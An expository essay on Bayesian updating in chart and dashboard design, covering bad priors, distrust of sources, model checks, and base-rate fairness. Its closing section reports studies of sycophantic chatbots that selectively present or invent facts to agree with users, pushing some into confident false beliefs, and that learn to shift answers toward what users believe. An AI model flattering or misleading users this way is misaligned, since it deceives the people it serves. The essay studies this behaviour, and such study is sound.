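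The table of errors gives some idea of how much coherence alone helps. The rival's certain gain was at most 0.02, while the difference between being right and wrong about H was about 1. A designer with limited time will usually help readers more by giving them better information than by making their beliefs coherent.

### Coherent readers with bad priors

Showing readers their own normative posterior, as Kim and colleagues did in 2020, helps them be consistent with what they already believed. Whether it makes them more accurate depends on how good those beliefs were. Pettigrew and Briggs cite Susan Vineberg's point that a person who can't shake off an unreasonable opinion may have to choose between being consistent and being reasonable, since bringing their other beliefs into line with it makes those beliefs less reasonable.

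The confident user, with the Beta(20,180) prior, sees 66 cases among 158 residents (42%) and has to decide whether to open a dementia unit, which is worthwhile if the true rate is above 30%. The table compares three answers the user might give, first if the chart is a good guide to the true rate and then if the chain's residents are unusual and the true rate is 25%.

| User's answer | Distance from the Bayesian answer | If the true rate is 42% | If the true rate is 25% |
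|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0 points | 18 points off, wrong decision | 1 point off, right decision |
| 35% | 11 points | 7 points off, right decision | 10 points off, wrong decision |
| 42% | 18 points | Exact, right decision | 17 points off, wrong decision |

The Bayesian score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the user needs help. The designer needs to know whether users' priors on this kind of topic are usually better than the data. People's guesses about films and lifespans match the real distributions well, so a tool that helped them combine those expectations with a small sample would probably make them more accurate. For correlations, the simulated Bayesian in the study by Koonchanok and colleagues did better overall when it ignored participants' stated priors. A designer in that position would do better to improve the prior, for example by showing how the rate varies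 across other chains, before helping with the updating.

### Readers who distrust the source

A reader may be right to respond weakly to a chart if they doubt where its data came from, even if a designer who sees this response wants to push them towards the data.

Suppose a reader thinks that figures from this kind of source typically miss the truth by about 7 percentage points in either direction, even when the sample is huge. If the rate is 42%, the reader should give a chart of 750,000 residents only as much weight as a perfectly random sample of about 50, and a chart of 158 as much as a random sample of about 38. These numbers are close to the median perceived sample sizes of 52 and 41 in Kim's 2019 study.

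The match is rough, since the two charts covered different topics. Distrust also can't be the whole explanation. The animated chart in Kim's next study made the large sample seem larger without giving people any reason to trust the source more, so some readers had evidently missed how much data there was.

Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, suggest that researchers model the bias a person expects from a source, to see how much of the person's departure from Bayes' rule might be due to distrust. A tool could do the same by asking readers how far off they think the source might be. Some readers would use the question to justify believing whatever they wanted, but asking still seems better than assuming full trust, because many dashboards come from organisations with an interest in what their readers conclude.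 If a care company's dashboard tells readers that they have underreacted to the company's own figures, it is trying to persuade them, even if it uses Bayes' rule to judge their reaction.

The honest way to change a distrustful reader's mind is to give them evidence about the source, such as how it chose the sample and how its past figures compared with later, better ones. If the evidence is good, a reader who follows Bayes' rule will give the data more weight without being steered.

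### Three other goals

Designers could aim at accurate beliefs, but only on topics where somebody eventually learns the truth. They could also aim at better decisions, as in the decision benchmarks, but they would need to know what users stand to gain or lose. Neither goal requires anyone to state a prior, though a researcher may still want priors to find out why readers went wrong.

Hullman and Gelman propose a different goal, which is to help people notice when their assumptions don't fit the data at all. They describe an exploratory chart as a model check. A person looking at it has some idea of what the data would look like if their assumptions were right, and compares that with the real data. In a formal version, a computer draws replicated datasets of the same size from the fitted model and displays them beside the real data.

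For the reader who considered only rates of 10% and 40%, the observed sample would be unlikely under either. At a rate of 40%, only about one in 800 samples of 100 residents would contain 25 or fewer cases, and at 10%, samples with 25 or more would be even rarer. If the reader saw simulated samples from both rates, they would probably notice that neither looked like the real one and reconsider the list of rates. Applying Bayes' rule more carefully would never prompt this. Hullman and Gelman regard helping people update and helping them check models as complementary, because updating works within a model already chosen and checking can show that the choice was wrong.

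Model checking has its own risk, since people often see patterns that mean nothing. Hullman and Gelman describe an experiment in which Zgraggen and colleagues gave 28 moderately experienced analysts samples from a population whose properties the researchers knew, and estimated that over 60% of the analysts' conclusions were false. One safeguard is the lineup, in which software hides the real chart among charts of data generated by a model with no pattern. If there are 20 charts in total, a viewer who sees nothing special in the real one has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it out.

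Simple design choices can also help. Hullman and Gelman report experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in which some novice analysts saw the individual data points and others saw only averages. Those who saw the points were less than a fifth as likely to describe a difference without mentioning its size. They were about 6 points less confident on a 100-point scale, and their conclusions depended more on whether the chart showed 50 records or 1,000. The designers got these results without asking anyone for a prior or showing anyone the right answer.

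### Base rates that people use and condemn

Accuracy can also conflict with fairness. If a man and a woman at a hospital have both performed surgery, Bayes' rule implies that the man is more likely to be a doctor, because most doctors in the United States are men and nurses sometimes perform minor surgery. If the prior probability of being a doctor is 67% for the man and 33% for the woman, and doctors are ten times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, the posteriors are 95% and 83%.

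In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) asked 199 people whether a man or a woman was more likely to be a doctor, and 93% said they were equally likely. The participants then read that a "person X" had said the man was more likely. They rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was on scales from 1 to 7, and the average rating was 2.3. In a later study, people with 30 cents to share gave person X an average of 4 cents after this statement, and 10 cents if person X had said the two were equally likely.

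Yet people made the same kind of judgment themselves. Other participants heard that one of two colleagues was a doctor and the other a nurse, and gave their own priors, likelihoods and posteriors. Beforehand, they gave the man an average 69% chance of being the doctor and the woman 30%. After learning that the person had performed surgery, they gave the man 86% and the woman 78%. Applying Bayes' rule to their own priors and likelihoods gave 88% and 72%.

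In the final study, 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the chance that a man or a woman who had spoken to air traffic control was a pilot, giving 90% for the man and 68% for the woman. They then rated person X's remark about doctors. The average rating was 3.3, still below the midpoint. Even the people who judged person X most harshly had given the man a higher chance of being a pilot.

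The participants may not have been hypocrites. Cao and colleagues suggest that people also applied a base rate to person X, since someone who volunteers such a remark is more likely to be sexist than to be reasoning from statistics. In the surgery study, up to about four in ten participants thought that only doctors perform surgery. If they were right, both people would certainly be doctors, so "equally likely" would be the Bayesian answer and person X would be wrong.

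How strongly participants condemned person X also depended on the job. When the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker, the average ratings of person X were close to neutral, and at least a third of participants agreed with the statement.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, September 2026) reports results from the same tasks with two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both used base rates in their own estimates and then condemned person X more harshly than people had. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1. Unlike people, the models were just as harsh when the job was butcher or firefighter.

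"Hypocrisy" seems the wrong word for much of this result. In 99% to 100% of trials in the hospital task, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If no nurses perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed it are equally certain to be doctors, so the models were consistent in calling person X inaccurate. They were instead inconsistent in often giving the person who had performed surgery less than a 100% chance of being the doctor. The harsh ratings for butchers and firefighters are harder to excuse this way.

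The human results should make designers cautious about tools that calculate a posterior for an individual from group statistics. A hiring dashboard that did this would give candidates from different groups different scores for identical records, and most users would probably call it unfair even if their own private estimates agreed with it. American courts don't allow jurors to treat group membership as evidence of guilt, however informative it might be. Better evidence about the individual reduces the conflict. If doctors were a hundred times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, instead of ten, the posteriors for the man and the woman would be 99.5% and 98%.

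### Flattering chatbots and Bayesian users

AI chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Recent work tests whether good updating would at least protect people from being misled by it.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule and wants to know whether a claim is true, starting from a belief of 50%. In each round the user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief, and a chatbot replies with one of two facts. Each fact points towards the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time, so one fact should multiply the odds of the side it supports by 1.5. An impartial bot picks one of the two at random. A flattering bot picks whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and may invent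 it.

With an impartial bot, the user almost never became at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. This happened more often the more the bot flattered, and in half of all conversations when the bot always flattered.

A ban on inventing facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If the user voices the false opinion, a bot that always flatters but never lies can find a true fact to support it whenever at least one of the two available facts points that way, which happens 64% of the time. If the user voices the true opinion, they see a misleading fact only 16% of the time. For an undecided user, these rates average 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. But once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the facts they see support it, and they tend to become surer still, even though every fact is true and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to each one.

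These users go wrong because they are certain that the bot is impartial. Like the reader who never considered a rate of 25%, they don't consider the possibility that is true. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a user who knows how the flattery works and learns from the conversation how common it is. This user was misled much less often, but a bot that flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies still misled them more often than an impartial bot did. When flattery was more frequent, the user noticed it and stopped learning much from the bot. A bot that flattered only with true facts was harder to detect and misled this user more often than one that made things up.

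Probability theory limits this risk for a user who starts at 50% and has the right model of the bot. The odds that such a user gives to a falsehood stay at 1 to 1 on average, however long the conversation lasts, so they can reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99. This limit applies to the average over all the levels of flattery the user thought possible, so the risk can be somewhat higher at a particular level. The naive user ran a risk of up to one in two, so nearly all the protection comes from having the right model of the source. Even a 1% risk is serious for a product with a billion users.

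Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. When a user tells a chatbot their best guess and it replies with examples drawn as though that guess were true, the examples reflect the user's own beliefs. The average belief across many users therefore does not change, but each user treats the examples as evidence about the world and becomes surer of their guess. The proof resembles the one behind iterated learning, in which a chain of a person's own answers reveals their prior.

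They tested this on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increasing by 2". Over three rounds, a chatbot gave the participants further examples that all fitted the true rule.

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
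|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by the chatbot without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise people enthusiastically but was not told which examples to give. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, so the harm seems to come more from the choice of examples than from the praise. More people dropped out of the group with random examples, which may have raised its success rate a little, but probably not by enough to explain a fivefold difference.

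The puzzle is artificial. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a much broader experiment, giving 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, donations and urn problems. People said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them, making 63% more arguments for their side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% expected the gap to widen. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, the narrowing disappeared, but the gap didn't become wider than it was without a chatbot.

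Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model of Bayesian users who expect flattery and subtract it. Suppose two people start at +1 and −1 on some scale, and the AI's honest advice would be 0. The AI shifts its advice half a point towards each person's view, giving +0.5 and −0.5. Both people expect this, correct the advice back to 0, and move a quarter of the way towards it, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.5. If the AI unexpectedly shifted its advice by 1.5 points, the corrected advice would match what each person already thought, and the gap would stay at 2. Someone who expected no flattery would take even the half-point shift at face value and so move less, though still in the right direction. In the experiment, people who used AI less often did move less, which fits the idea that they had learned less about its flattery.

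The models differ in how flattery affects the information users get. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the AI shifts its advice by a roughly predictable amount, and a user who knows the amount can correct for it. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the bot leaves facts out, and the user can't recover them by correcting for the flattery. Real conversations probably involve both. The experiment's conversations were short and mostly about unfamiliar problems, so it can't rule out the long spirals that the simulations describe.

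Users' sensible habits may even encourage an AI to flatter them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) considers users who check an AI's answer more often when it surprises them, which is a Bayesian user's best policy under some conditions. Because these users check less when an answer is close to what they already believe, the AI's best policy is to shift its answers towards their beliefs.

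A tool that asks users for a prior records what they expect and could use it to flatter them, especially if it also chooses which data to show next. A printed chart can't do this because it shows everyone the same data. Designers who ask for priors should use them to explain the data or to score the update, and should choose the data without looking at the priors.
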